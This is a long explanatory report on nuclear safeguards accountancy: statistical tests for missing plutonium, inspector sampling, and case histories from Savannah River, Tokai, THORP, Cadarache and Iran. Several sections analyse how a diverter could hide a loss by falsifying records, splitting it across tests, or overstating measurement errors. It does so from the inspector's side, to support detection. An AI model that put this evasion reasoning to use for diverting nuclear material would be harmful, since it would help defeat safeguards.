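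The best possible test for the steady loss is the sum of all 60 MUFs, as the theorem requires. The sum has an uncertainty of 154 kg, so it detects a loss of 500 kg with a probability of 94.5%. For a 95% probability, the loss would have to be 508 kg, or more than 60 significant quantities. Better instruments with a systematic input error of 0.3%, roughly what the IAEA's current target values imply for a new plant, would reduce the 508 kg to about 186 kg.

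The results for 50 kg depend on favourable assumptions. The simulated plant ran steadily, its operator reported honest figures, its calibration errors stayed constant for 300 working days, and the tests used the exact correlations between balances. At a real plant with a systematic input error of 1%, each recalibration would typically shift the weekly MUF by about 3.5 kg, nearly three times the weekly theft in the 40-week pattern. Unless the inspector's model allowed for the recalibration, this shift could look like the start of a theft. Avenhaus and colleagues left open how well the residual tests would perform if the assumed correlations were wrong.

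They concluded that no single test was best for every pattern and recommended using two, one based on the cumulative sum and one on the residuals. If each test has a false alarm probability of 2.5%, the probability that at least one gives a false alarm cannot exceed 5%. Running every available test at once would make false alarms hard to control.

### Establishing a clean baseline

The residual tests work best if inspectors can be sure that nobody is stealing during the first balances. They can then attribute any persistent MUF in that period to calibration errors and unmeasured losses, and subtract it later. Accumulated measurement error limits the detection of a protracted loss. Zerrweck (1984), in *Bewertung von Test- und Schätzverfahren zur Entdeckung von Materialverlusten*, a study of tests for material losses, found that a period known to be free of losses could overcome this limit,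 while intermediate tests and more complex mathematics could not in principle do so. Inspectors could then control a period several times as long as the loss-free one, with short-term systematic errors setting the remaining limit.

The difficulty then is getting a reliable baseline. The Office of Technology Assessment expected inspectors to begin collecting baseline data during commissioning, first with unirradiated fuel and then with spent fuel. An operator planning a later theft could spoil the baseline by secretly adding and removing plutonium at random, making the MUFs appear to vary more than they really did. The IAEA planned to compare any suspiciously large variation with its target values and with results from similar plants. However, there are few large reprocessing plants and most have unique designs, so comparisons between plants are weak evidence. The baseline also has to be renewed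 when instruments change, and each renewal requires another period in which inspectors can rule out theft by other means.

### Published limits and the trials at Tokai

Near-real-time accountancy is estimated to detect much smaller losses at a large plant than a yearly balance, for which the limit is usually given as 200 kg or more. Some experts thought it might detect a sudden loss of 8 kg even at an 800-tonne plant. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that *Investigations on Detection Sensitivity of the NRTA Method* (Gupta, Bicking and Koutsouvelis, 1985) found a limit no better than about 17 kg for an abrupt loss and 24 kg for a protracted one, using Page's test for the latter. Another estimate put the limits at 15 to 30 kg, up to ten times better than conventional accountancy.

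The figure for abrupt losses is consistent with the weekly uncertainty of 4 kg in the Karlsruhe model. A single weekly test with a 5% false alarm probability would detect a loss of 13 kg with 95% probability. Keeping the overall false alarm probability to 5% over 60 independent tests would raise the detectable loss to about 19 kg, which is more than two significant quantities but far less than a yearly balance would need.

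The 24 kg figure for protracted losses calls for more caution. By the theorem, frequent balances cannot improve on the yearly test when the thief chooses the least detectable pattern. A limit this far below the usual yearly figure must therefore come from smaller errors in the yearly balance, a more detectable pattern of theft, or a baseline that removes most of the calibration error. In the Karlsruhe simulations, the detectable amount ranged from less than 50 kg to about 500 kg, depending on whether the theft affected every balance or only some.

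Most of the practical experience came from Tokai in Japan. *An integrated Near-Real-Time Materials Accountancy Safeguards system* (Sawahata, Ikawa and colleagues, 1981) describes a feasibility study for the plant's process area, part of an international program to test safeguards techniques there. Initial results indicated that the method would meet the IAEA's quantity and timeliness goals, and the researchers went on to field tests.

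Tokai had about a ninth of Rokkasho's capacity. With an uncertainty of 1% of throughput, even a yearly balance at Tokai would have a standard deviation of about 7 kg, compared with 64 kg for an 800-tonne plant with the same kind of fuel. The goals were therefore much easier to meet at Tokai than they would be at Rokkasho. In 1995, the Office of Technology Assessment expected the performance of near-real-time accountancy at large plants to remain uncertain for some time.

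## Checking that the operator's figures are true

The tests described so far assume the operator reports its figures honestly. Inspectors calculate the MUF from the operator's records, so a dishonest operator can alter the records until the balance closes. If someone takes four 2 kg cans of plutonium from a store and the operator still lists them as present and full, the recorded closing stock is 8 kg too high and the MUF does not change. Even perfectly accurate instruments would not reveal the loss unless inspectors checked the records against the cans.

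Burr, Bonner and colleagues point out in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards* that a country's domestic safeguards normally don't consider the possibility that the operator has falsified its figures. International inspectors have to consider it, because the state and the operator may be working together.

### Two ways to hide a loss

*Material Accountability and Its Verification* (Avenhaus and Nakicenovic, 1975) distinguishes two diversion strategies. A diverter can take material, leave the records alone, and hope that the resulting MUF looks like measurement error. Or the diverter can falsify the records so that the balance closes, and hope that inspectors do not check the false entries or cannot measure well enough to notice. A diverter can also combine the two. In the example of the four cans, the operator might list two as full and let the other 4 kg appear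 as MUF.

An operator can falsify measurements in the laboratory. At a reprocessing plant, the operator could dilute samples from the input tank so that the recorded receipts are too low, or concentrate samples of the product or waste so that the recorded removals are too high. Either change would let someone take the difference between the true and recorded amounts without affecting the MUF.

### How many items to check

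Inspectors rarely have time to remeasure everything, so they check a sample. They sort the items into classes of similar material, such as cans of oxide powder or drums of waste. They then choose items at random from the operator's list, find them and measure them again. The operator must commit to the list before learning which items the inspectors have chosen, because otherwise it could correct just those entries.

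Suppose a class contains N items, and the diverter has to falsify d of them to hide the loss. If inspectors check n items, each falsified item has a chance of about 1 − n/N of escaping the sample. The chance that all d escape is about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β, the acceptable chance of missing the loss, gives the sample size:

n ≈ N × (1 − β^(1/d))

Finding a single falsified item counts as detection. Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the IAEA's formula approximates the exact probability of drawing at least one falsified item.

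If a store holds 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium each, a diverter who wants 8 kg has to empty four. For a 95% detection probability, β is 0.05, and the formula gives a sample size of 200 × (1 − 0.05^(1/4)) = 105.4. The exact calculation gives 105 cans, more than half the store. If inspectors checked only 20 cans, they would miss all four empty ones about 65% of the time.

The share of items that inspectors have to check falls as the number of falsified items rises. In one example from the IAEA's statistical manual, a fuel plant has 12,000 containers with 20 kg of uranium each, and the inspectors want to detect a loss of 1,500 kg. A diverter would have to empty 75 containers to take that much, so checking 470, or 4% of the total, is enough.

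A diverter gains nothing by spreading the theft over several classes, as long as inspectors set the sample size for each class as if the whole theft came from it. If half of the theft comes from each of two classes, the chance of missing it in each class rises from 5% to √0.05, or about 22%, but the chance of missing it in both is 22% of 22%, or 5%.

### Cans that are only slightly short

The formula assumes that inspectors recognize every falsified item they measure. An empty can is easy to recognize, but a diverter could instead take a little from many cans. The table shows the exact sample sizes for the store of 200 cans if someone removes 8 kg.

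| Taken from each can | Cans affected | Cans to check for 95% detection | Shortfall the instrument must recognize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 4 | 105 | 100% |
| 0.4 kg | 20 | 27 | 20% |
| 0.2 kg | 40 | 13 | 10% |
| 0.04 kg | 200 | 1 | 2% |

Inspectors must check many cans to find a few empty ones, but the checks can be crude. The IAEA's manual includes tipping a container to judge its weight as one such check. If every can is 2% short, any can the inspectors choose will be a falsified one, but the shortfall may be too small for them to detect.

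Inspectors usually flag an item if the two measurements differ by more than three standard deviations of the expected difference. If the standard deviation is 5%, the limit is 15%. A can that contains 2% less than declared would exceed this limit about 0.5% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a correctly declared can.

The IAEA's manual therefore plans for more than one kind of measurement. It treats a rough instrument as reliable only for shortfalls of at least four times its standard deviation, or 20% for an instrument with a 5% error. Inspectors look for smaller shortfalls by measuring fewer items more accurately. In the example, they would check 105 cans with the rough instrument and 27 with the better one. They have to combine the results to find shortfalls too small to see in any single can.

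### The difference statistic

For each class, inspectors average the differences between the operator's figures and their own, then scale the average up to the whole class:

D for a class = number of items × average of (operator's figure − inspector's figure)

Suppose the operator lists 2 kg for each of the 200 cans, but each holds 1.96 kg. If inspectors measure 50 cans and find an average difference of 0.04 kg, D for the store is 200 × 0.04 = 8 kg. The IAEA's manual reports that D is the best possible statistic when the operator has falsified every item by the same amount.

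As in the operator's own balance, averaging reduces only the random error. With a random error of 5% in each comparison, or 0.1 kg, the random part of the uncertainty in D is 200 × 0.1 / √50 = 2.8 kg. With a systematic error of 1%, the systematic part is 4 kg, however many cans the inspectors check. The table gives the chance of detecting the 8 kg loss when the false alarm probability is 5%.

| Cans checked | Systematic error | Uncertainty of D | Chance of detection |
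|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 4.9 kg | 50% |
| 200 | 1% | 4.2 kg | 60% |
| 50 | 0.25% | 3.0 kg | 85% |

Checking every can instead of a quarter of them raises the detection probability by only 10 percentage points, while reducing the systematic error to a quarter of its size raises it by 35. With a 1% systematic error, the detection probability could not exceed 64%, even if inspectors measured every can many times.

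### Correcting the operator's balance

Inspectors estimate how much the operator's figures have distorted the MUF by adding the D values for the opening stock and receipts, then subtracting those for the shipments, waste and closing stock. Subtracting this total D from the MUF gives MUF − D, the operator's balance corrected by the inspectors' findings.

The IAEA's manual illustrates this with a plant that has perfect instruments. The plant starts with 1,000 units, receives 500, ships 800 and should end with 700. Someone removes 100 units, leaving 600.

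| What the operator records | MUF | D | MUF − D |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true closing stock, 600 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A closing stock of 700 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| A closing stock of 630 and shipments of 820 | 50 | −50 | 100 |

MUF − D is 100 units in every case. At a real plant, this holds only on average, because of measurement and sampling errors, and only for material that the inspectors have a chance to check.

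The correction replaces some of the operator's measurement errors with the inspectors'. If inspectors remeasured everything, the operator's figures would cancel out, and MUF − D would be a balance made entirely from the inspectors' measurements. With a sample, there is an additional error from scaling up a limited number of comparisons. The IAEA's manual gives the result as:

variance of (MUF − D) = variance of D − variance of MUF + 2 × variance from shared errors

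Shared errors are systematic errors that the operator and inspectors have in common, for example because they use the same sampling equipment. They cancel when the two sets of measurements are compared, so they do not appear in D, but they remain in MUF − D.

At the manual's mixed-fuel plant, the uncertainty is 3.3 kg of plutonium for the MUF, 5.2 kg for D and 4.6 kg for MUF − D. Subtracting D to protect against false records therefore increases the uncertainty of the balance by about 40%. At the manual's uranium fuel plant, the same correction reduces the uncertainty slightly, from 212 kg to 202 kg.

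Independent measurements matter because an inspector who analyzes a sample that the operator has wrongly diluted will get the same wrong answer as the operator. Inspectors also depend partly on others when they share a laboratory with national authorities, as they do at Rokkasho.

### Inspection as a game

Avenhaus and Nakicenovic treat the choice between the two strategies as a game, as Avenhaus later did with the timing of thefts. The diverter decides how much of a fixed total to hide in measurement error and how much to hide with false records. The inspector decides how to divide the measurement effort among classes of material, and the permitted false alarms between a test on the MUF and a test on D. In both games, the aim is to find the highest detection probability that the inspector can guarantee, whatever the diverter chooses.

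The mixed-fuel plant shows why a combined strategy is attractive. Suppose someone diverts 12 kg of plutonium. The inspectors either test MUF and D separately, with a false alarm probability of 2.5% each, or test MUF − D alone, with a false alarm probability of 5%. The calculation allows for the correlation between MUF and D but omits the extra sampling error that arises when only some items are false.

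| How the diverter hides 12 kg | Separate tests on MUF and D | Single test on MUF − D |
|---|---|---|
| All in measurement error | 96% | 83% |
| All in false records | 65% | 83% |
| About 3.5 kg in measurement error and 8.5 kg in false records | 53% | 83% |

The separate tests are more likely to detect a loss if the diverter does not falsify the records, but a diverter who knows about the tests can reduce the detection probability to 53% by dividing the loss between them. The single test responds to the total loss, so dividing it does not help the diverter. The IAEA prefers MUF − D for this reason, according to its manual.

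Avenhaus and Nakicenovic nonetheless kept the tests separate, because a separate alarm shows at once whether the problem is in the operator's data or in the balance. In *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*, Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017) say that IAEA inspectors can take either approach. They can analyze MUF − D, or they can test the individual differences and D and then rely on the operator's balance if they find nothing significant. In the example, the second approach gives the diverter an opportunity that MUF − D removes. Inspectors could use MUF − D to decide whether to raise an alarm, and the separate results to decide where to look first.

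The diverter also has to decide how many items to falsify. Avenhaus, Beedgen and Goeres (1983), in *Sampling for the Verification of Materials Balances*, compared falsifying every item slightly with falsifying only some items by larger amounts, using data from a plant in Hanau, Germany, that made highly enriched uranium fuel. When inspectors relied on D, falsifying every item was better for the diverter if the detection probability was below 50%, and falsifying only some was better above 50%.

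D varies more when only some items have false figures, because it then depends on how many of those items happen to be in the sample. If the loss is large enough to push D past the alarm threshold on average, this extra variation gives the diverter a better chance of staying below the threshold. It makes an accidental alarm more likely if the loss is small.

Inspectors can also use the game to decide where to focus their effort. For a reprocessing plant near Buffalo, New York, Avenhaus and Nakicenovic found that nearly all the effort spent checking concentrations should go to the product, but that inspectors should also check at least one batch each of input and waste. Game theory changes little for simple sampling. In the example of 12,000 uranium containers, it gives a sample of 479 instead of 470.

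### Estimating errors from pairs of measurements

All these calculations require the sizes of the operator's and inspectors' measurement errors. Analysts estimate these by comparing the operator's and inspector's figures for the same items in earlier inspections. They cannot rely on the variation between repeated measurements, because each party seldom measures an item more than once.

The standard method comes from the statistician Frank Grubbs. True differences between items affect both sets of figures, while each party's random errors affect only its own. The covariance, which measures how far the two sets rise and fall together, therefore estimates the variance of the true contents. This gives:

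variance of the inspector's random error = variance of the inspector's figures − covariance of the two sets

If the inspector's figures for a group of cans have a variance of 2,600 g² and their covariance with the operator's figures is 100 g², the inspector's random error has a variance of 2,500 g², or a standard deviation of 50 g. The same calculation with the operator's figures gives the operator's random error. Analysts estimate systematic errors from how much the average results shift from one inspection to the next, after allowing for random error and for differences between the items.

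Paired measurements can also reveal the "dark uncertainty" that a calculation from known causes leaves out. Burr and colleagues report calculated random errors of up to about 1% for one gamma-ray method of measuring uranium enrichment, but paired measurements of the uranium-235 in drums of uranium oxide showed errors of 2–4%.

However, the estimates are poor when there are few pairs. In simulations with five inspections of ten items each, Bonner and colleagues found that the estimate of the operator's random error had a relative standard deviation of 8–37%, depending on how the errors were distributed. For the systematic error, it was about 50%, because that error changes only once per inspection and the fifty pairs therefore contained only five examples of it. With two inspections of five items each, even the random error estimate had a relative standard deviation of about 50%.

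Burr (2016) examined how this affects inspection planning. In a simulated class of 200 items, inspectors needed to check 22 to detect a shift of 8 kg with 95% probability. When they estimated the errors from only four earlier pairs, their calculated sample size was typically wrong by about 13 items, compared with six to eight when they used larger sets of pairs. Burr concluded that two inspections of two items each were too few, and that three to five inspections of ten items each were usually feasible.

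Poor estimates of measurement error also make the detection probabilities for a series of balances unreliable. Bonner and colleagues simulated a loss over four consecutive months at a plant with monthly balances, assuming that the estimates of the random and systematic errors had relative standard deviations of 30% and 50%. The detection probability of the cumulative MUF test ranged from 11% to 92%, so a single published figure for that test would mean little. Page's test on the residuals was much less affected, and its detection probability never fell below 96%. That result applies only to a loss with a clear beginning and end.

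False alarm rates become uncertain too. Burr and colleagues considered a case in which the inspector has ten pairs from each of three earlier inspections, and random and systematic errors are equal in size. If the inspector sets the limit for a single item at 1.65 estimated standard deviations, aiming for a 5% false alarm probability, there is only a 38% chance that the true probability is 5% or less.

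One proposal is to use a tolerance interval, which sets the limit high enough to allow for errors in the estimates. To be 99% confident of keeping false alarms to 5%, the inspector would need a limit of 2.94 standard deviations, so the customary limit of three is just enough in this case. If the systematic error were four times the random error, the limit would have to be 4.23. However, a higher limit lets larger falsifications pass.

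### Why an operator might overstate its errors

An operator planning a diversion has a reason to overstate its measurement errors, because a larger balance uncertainty raises the alarm threshold. If the example plant's operator convinced inspectors that the uncertainty was 80 kg instead of 45 kg, the threshold would rise from 74 kg to 132 kg. With the actual measurement errors unchanged, the chance of detecting a loss of 148 kg would fall from 95% to 64%.

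Inspectors can guard against overstated measurement errors by estimating the operator's errors from paired measurements instead of accepting the claimed values. With only a few pairs, however, they may be unable to reject a claimed error even if it is twice the true one. They can also compare the claimed errors with the IAEA's target values.

The plant's past balances provide another check. If the balance uncertainty were really 80 kg, the MUF should be more than 80 kg from zero in about one year in three. If the errors are independent from year to year, the chance that ten unadjusted balances in a row would be within 30 kg of zero is less than 1 in 100,000. A record like that would suggest that the operator had overstated its errors or adjusted its figures to make the balances close.

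These comparisons work less well if the operator deliberately measures badly, because the paired measurements and the past balances would then show large errors too. INFCIRC/153 requires measurement systems to meet the latest international standards or match them in quality, so inspectors can object to poor measurements even when the operator has described their errors correctly.

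## Investigating a balance that does not close

When the MUF exceeds the alarm threshold, or drifts in the same direction year after year, the operator and the inspectors have to find out why. They usually start with the explanations that are easiest to check. They go through the records, remeasure whatever they still can, and then look for bias in calculated figures and for plutonium in waste, scrap and equipment. If they still can't explain the MUF, the operator may have to clean out the plant or take it apart. They consider whether someone removed the material only after the other explanations have failed.

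No one proved that missing material had been diverted in any of the cases below, but the accounts alone could seldom rule it out. This is mostly because staff who want to explain a gap by material elsewhere in the plant have to measure that material, which is usually the hardest to measure.

### Records first, then new measurements

Clerical mistakes often produce recognizable patterns, such as the equal and opposite errors that a misdated shipment causes in two successive balances. A gap that matches the contents of a single can or batch suggests that staff counted it twice or left it out.

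Correcting the records can take a long time when the mistake is in a state's declaration. The IAEA measured less uranium in waste that Iran sent to its Uranium Conversion Facility than Iran had declared. Iran admitted an error and corrected the declaration after many rounds of checks, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2024). The declared figure had been too high from the start, so no uranium had gone missing after the declaration.

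If the records are in order, staff weigh the stock again and reanalyze any samples they have kept. This can expose a misread scale or a badly mixed sample, but it does little to reduce the balance uncertainty. If the example plant measured its whole closing inventory a second time with the same instruments, the uncertainty would fall only from 45.1 kg to 44.9 kg, because most of it comes from material that the plant dissolved or shipped months earlier.

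The company Cogema made mixed plutonium and uranium fuel at Cadarache in southern France. In 2002 Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, reported an unacceptable amount of plutonium unaccounted for there after its yearly inventory check. According to Lyman, the explanation was that the inspectors' measurements differed from the operator's and that the plant held old, poorly defined material that was difficult to account for. Euratom repeated the finding in its 2003 report and accepted Cogema's explanation in 2004. Lyman asks why old material should have caused a discrepancy only in 2002. One possible answer is that staff had carried the same recorded values forward from one inventory to the next, so that errors in them cancelled until someone remeasured the material.

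### Calculated receipts and plutonium in waste

The next place to look is any figure in the books that staff calculated or estimated. The Savannah River plant in South Carolina, which separated plutonium for US nuclear weapons, provides the best-documented example. In a report to Congress, GAO's *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing And The Problems Of Safeguarding* (1980), US government auditors found that the plant's inventory differences for fiscal years 1955 to 1978 added up to a net shortage of 145.5 kg of plutonium, or 18 significant quantities. Single years ranged from a shortage of 62.7 kg to an overage of 61.8 kg. The Department of Energy attributed the total to the following sources:

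| Source of the difference | Plutonium (kg; a minus sign means an overage) |
|---|---|
| Calculated content of the fuel compared with the measured input | 98.3 |
| Measurement uncertainties | 89.2 |
| Shipper/receiver differences | −11.0 |
| Accounting corrections | −9.8 |
| Corrections for normal operating losses | −21.1 |
| Other | −0.1 |
| **Net shortage** | **145.5** |

The largest item came from the formula for how much plutonium the reactors produced, which was uncertain by about 10% on average. The plant's managers revised the formula in 1955, 1963 and 1967, each time because it disagreed with the amount recovered. Up to fiscal year 1967, the plant measured 138 kg more than the formula predicted. After the fuel's enrichment changed in 1968, it measured 237 kg less than predicted. The 98.3 kg is the net difference between these two errors.

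Fitting a formula to past recoveries removes a bias, but it could also hide a theft. If someone had steadily taken 4% of the plutonium before it reached the input tank, the managers would have concluded that the reactors produced 4% less than they had thought. Department officials believed that counting the fuel rods gave enough protection against this. This is reasonable for intensely radioactive fuel, but the assurance then comes from the rod count, not the plutonium balance.

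The second item, 89.2 kg, is a less satisfactory explanation. The plant's measurements of plutonium concentration were uncertain by 2–5% at both the input and the product tanks. Errors of that size could have caused the shortage, but they could equally have concealed a loss. GAO concluded that the Department had no valid basis for assuming that nobody had diverted any plutonium. The Department investigated only when a difference fell outside a control range, which it had set from the plant's own history. More than 8 kg could go missing without pushing the difference outside that range.

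In November 1977 the contractor running the plant received instructions to exclude the differences between calculated and measured production from the inventory difference and to reduce the accumulated total by 37.7 kg, an adjustment that did not locate any plutonium. A government manager had earlier argued that such a change would cut the reported differences by about half and help the nuclear industry gain public acceptance. A better reason for the exclusion is that an error in a reactor calculation reveals little about losses inside the separation process.

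The Department objected that GAO misled readers by linking these shortages to commercial plants, where safeguards would be different. GAO replied that the limits of measurement would be the same. The Department had a stronger case than GAO allowed, because some of the error came from old equipment. The plant was about to spend $130,000 on instruments that it expected to reduce the uncertainty in concentration from 2–5% to 0.2%. But new instruments could not improve the measurements from earlier years, and the 145.5 kg remained a matter of judgment.

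A similar gap built up at Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant, which began operating in 1977. In January 2003 Japan acknowledged that the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the fuel it received was estimated to contain. This was nearly 3% of all the plutonium the plant had processed. A few months later Japan reduced the unexplained part to 59 kg, saying that 12 kg had stayed in the cladding hulls, 106 kg had gone into high-level liquid waste, and 29 kg had decayed into americium.

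The figure for decay is plausible. The plant must have processed about 7,000 kg of plutonium, and if a tenth of that was plutonium-241, roughly 33 kg would have decayed in one year between the reactor and the measurement. The figure for liquid waste is more doubtful. GAO put the average uncertainty of Savannah River's waste measurements at about 20%. If Tokai's total was equally uncertain, the 106 kg could easily be wrong by 21 kg, and so could the remaining 59 kg. Lyman also questioned how Japan arrived at such precise numbers.

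The revised gap is less than 1% of the plutonium processed, which is no longer surprising for a plant of this kind, but it is still more than seven significant quantities. Japan explained most of the difference within a few months of publishing the total, but by then the plant had been running for about 25 years.

### A leak that showed up first in the accounts

Missing material may also be inside the plant but in the wrong place. In February 2005 an audit of Sellafield, THORP's site in Britain, reported a plutonium MUF of 29.6 kg. The operator, BNFL, said this did not mean that any plutonium had left its plants, and described THORP's statistical system as the most advanced in the world. The figure alone is not grounds for either alarm or reassurance. It is close to the example plant's 30 kg, which measurement error could easily explain.

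At THORP, a pipe feeding one of the two tanks where staff measured the incoming dissolved fuel failed. By the time they found the leak, 83.4 cubic meters of solution had escaped inside the plant, containing an estimated 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium. Several safety indicators that should have revealed the leak were malfunctioning. The safeguards department gave the first warning in March 2005, about eight months after the leak began, when it found an abnormal shipper/receiver difference. It took another month to establish that there was a leak.

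The delay is easier to understand when the leak is compared with the usual difference between the calculated and measured amounts of plutonium in spent fuel. At full capacity THORP would have processed about 800 tonnes in eight months, so 19 tonnes is about 2.4% of the total. At West Valley, New York, the only commercial reprocessing plant to have operated in the United States, the difference averaged 2.6% for power reactor fuel. A leak of this size could therefore pass for an ordinary error in the reactor calculations until enough batches had shown a shortfall. If THORP was running below capacity, the leak was a larger share of its input and should have been easier to detect.

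BNFL's inquiry praised the safeguards department but said that the accounts were designed to provide overall balances, not to follow material promptly. It recommended a separate system for tracking material. Lyman found this baffling, because BNFL and Euratom had told a conference in 2001 that near-real-time accountancy was fully operational at THORP, a claim he called a bluff.

That judgment may be too harsh. The solution escaped on its way into the tank, before staff had measured it, so a balance that started from the tank measurement would not have included it. Weekly balances of the process area could have worked as intended and still missed the leak. The case shows that whether a balance can detect a loss depends heavily on where the boundary of the balance area lies. BNFL and Euratom still have to explain why nobody was watching the step before the boundary as closely.

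Finding the spilled solution explained the missing fuel without the need to suppose a theft, but the amount remained less certain. A 5% uncertainty in measuring the plutonium in the solution would be about 9.5 kg, more than one significant quantity.

### Material left in the equipment

Hold-up is a common cause of a MUF that keeps growing. Powder sticks to the inside of gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium through built-in gloves, and collects in cracks, corners and pores, so each year's inventory misses a little more of it. Kuperman and colleagues note that dismantling and careful cleaning may be the only way to resolve such a gap.

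Operators are reluctant to carry out a clean-out inventory. Even at Savannah River, where staff could flush tanks and pipes with chemicals, each one took at least two to four weeks, during which the plant could not process fuel. The plant carried out six in five years. In a powder plant, staff may have to cut gloveboxes open.

The plutonium fuel plant at Tokai, which makes mixed plutonium and uranium fuel, had an unusually severe hold-up problem soon after it began operating in 1988. Its operator, the state-owned company PNC, worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory on a system to measure the plutonium from outside the gloveboxes. Biases in the measurements contributed to an overall uncertainty of about 15%. By 1994 the plant's MUF had reached about 69 kg of plutonium.

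Suppose the system had measured exactly 69 kg in the gloveboxes, so that hold-up appeared to explain the whole gap. If the 15% is one standard deviation, the uncertainty would be about 10 kg. At the usual 5% level, the measurement would still be consistent with a true amount 17 kg lower, which would leave two significant quantities unexplained. Excluding a loss of 8 kg with the same confidence would have required an uncertainty of about 7%. Repeating the measurement would not have been enough to achieve this, because part of the error was bias.

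The IAEA therefore asked PNC to cut open the gloveboxes, take out the plutonium and analyze it in a laboratory. PNC refused, and the dispute continued until the Nuclear Control Institute made the discrepancy public in 1994. PNC then shut down the plant, recovered the material, and installed new gloveboxes and better measuring equipment at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg.

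This is the clearest example of an operator closing a gap by finding the material, since most of the 69 kg was in the equipment. But PNC did not finish the work until more than two years after the problem became public and eight years after the plant opened. The remainder could still have been slightly more than one significant quantity.

Scrap caused a related problem at Tokai. Decades of fuel research and production had left 100 to 150 kg of plutonium in scrap, according to press reports in the mid-1990s. Moisture and other impurities in some of the scrap produced extra neutrons and disturbed the neutron counters, so measurements of the dirtiest scrap were uncertain by 10–50%. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 4% for a scrap store.

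| Uncertainty in measuring 150 kg of plutonium in scrap | Standard deviation | Loss detected with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6 kg | 20 kg |
| 10% | 15 kg | 49 kg |
| 50% | 75 kg | 247 kg |

As with the hold-up, the remedy was to change the material instead of the instrument. Dissolving and purifying scrap makes it uniform enough for a laboratory sample to represent the whole. In 1998 the IAEA announced a five-year program in which the operator would gradually treat the scrap this way.

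### Balances at plants being dismantled

Dismantling a plant should show where its missing material went, and sometimes it turns up much more than expected. In 2009, while the fuel plant at Cadarache was being dismantled, its owner, France's Atomic Energy Commission, raised its estimate of the plutonium left in the gloveboxes from about 8 kg to as much as 39 kg. It had already recovered about 22 kg. France's nuclear safety authority halted the work because too much plutonium in one place could start a chain reaction.

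The extra 31 kg, almost four significant quantities, had been in the building all along. Unless other errors offset it, it should have appeared as missing in earlier balances. Hold-up may therefore have contributed to the gap that Euratom reported in 2002, even though Euratom had accepted a different explanation. The find also shows how unreliable hold-up estimates made while a plant is operating can be. Subtracting the original estimate of 8 kg from a MUF of 39 kg would have left inspectors with 31 kg that looked like a possible theft.

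Recovered material makes the balance harder to interpret. Suppose a plant wrote off 30 kg as MUF over ten years, all of which was stuck in its gloveboxes. When workers dismantle the gloveboxes and measure the material inside, the MUF for that period will be −30 kg. If somebody takes 10 kg during the work, it will be −20 kg. Both figures are gains, and nobody knows in advance how large the gain should be, so −20 kg would look like a clean-out that recovered a little less than hoped.

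Several Japanese plants are in this position. *Material balance evaluation at bulk-handling facilities in the decommissioning stage*, by Kumakura, Portaix, Norman and colleagues from Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center and the IAEA, describes the difficulties. Much of the stock no longer moves, and operators may decide not to measure it again, declaring it instead from earlier inventory values or estimates. Cleaning also brings out material that staff could not reach before, which they may only be able to estimate. If one part of the plant has shut down while another is still running, a single MUF figure covers both.

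Kumakura and colleagues warn that both the MUF and D, the statistic that compares the operator's figures with the inspectors', may then be unreliable. An evaluator who doesn't know which items staff have remeasured cannot estimate the operator's errors properly. They recommend giving evaluators more information, including the plant's current condition, its sampling procedures, and the sources of uncertainty at each stage of the shutdown. For material that stays in storage, inspectors therefore rely more on seals and item checks than on the balance.

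### When to consider removal

Investigating removal last makes sense if most gaps have innocent causes, and the cases above suggest that many do, but it also gives a thief time. Kuperman and colleagues describe the dilemma inspectors face while a gap is unexplained. Inspectors who declare a possible theft may well be raising a false alarm, but if they wait until they are sure, they may miss the deadline for timely warning.

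The clean-out at Tokai took about two years, so inspectors could not have waited for it and still met the customary one-month goal for detecting diversion of separated plutonium. It makes sense to check for removal while looking for innocent causes. Inspectors can examine seals, camera recordings and exit records within days, and those records may be harder to obtain later. At Savannah River, the Department of Energy instead assumed that nobody had diverted anything as long as the difference stayed within its historical range.

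The case that came closest to suggesting diversion, at Iran's Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran, involved the least important material. In August 2011, IAEA inspectors measured the laboratory's natural uranium metal and process waste and found 19.8 kg less than Iran had declared. Iran had still not explained the difference six months later, Iran Times reported. The IAEA asked to see records of experiments in making uranium metal between 1995 and 2002, and to speak to the staff involved. Iran replied that it no longer had the records, according to Arab News.

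The missing 19.8 kg was only 0.2% of a significant quantity of natural uranium, but the United States feared that Iran had used the metal in weapons research.

The IAEA returned to the missing uranium in a wider assessment in May 2025. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025), the Agency connected the uranium with activities at four undeclared sites, three of which it judged to have been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear program. The IAEA (2025) assessed that a disc of natural uranium metal had been drilled and processed at one of them, Lavisan-Shian.

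This assessment does not prove that the 19.8 kg went to those sites, but it makes an innocent explanation harder to assume than at Tokai or THORP, where people eventually found the material. The balance supplied the first clue, but it could not have shown what the uranium was for. Showing that required evidence from places that were not in Iran's accounts.

### Stock that inspectors cannot reach

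Iran's highly enriched uranium is unaccounted for in the ordinary sense, and news reports often describe it that way, but it is not MUF. The IAEA has had no access since June 2025 to the sites where Iran kept this material, so there is no measured closing inventory to compare with the books.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked the country again from February 28, 2026. The opening figure for the material balance is fairly good. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on June 13, 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, and the agency estimated the rest from Iran's information and the plants' past operating records. At 60% enrichment, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

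The IAEA reported that it could give no information about the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. It had lost continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record from inspections, seals and cameras which shows that previously verified material has not been moved or altered. Satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the material, but they could not show whether anyone had moved uranium. The IAEA had told Iran in January 2026 that, without declarations and access to check them, it would be unable to conclude that no material had been diverted.

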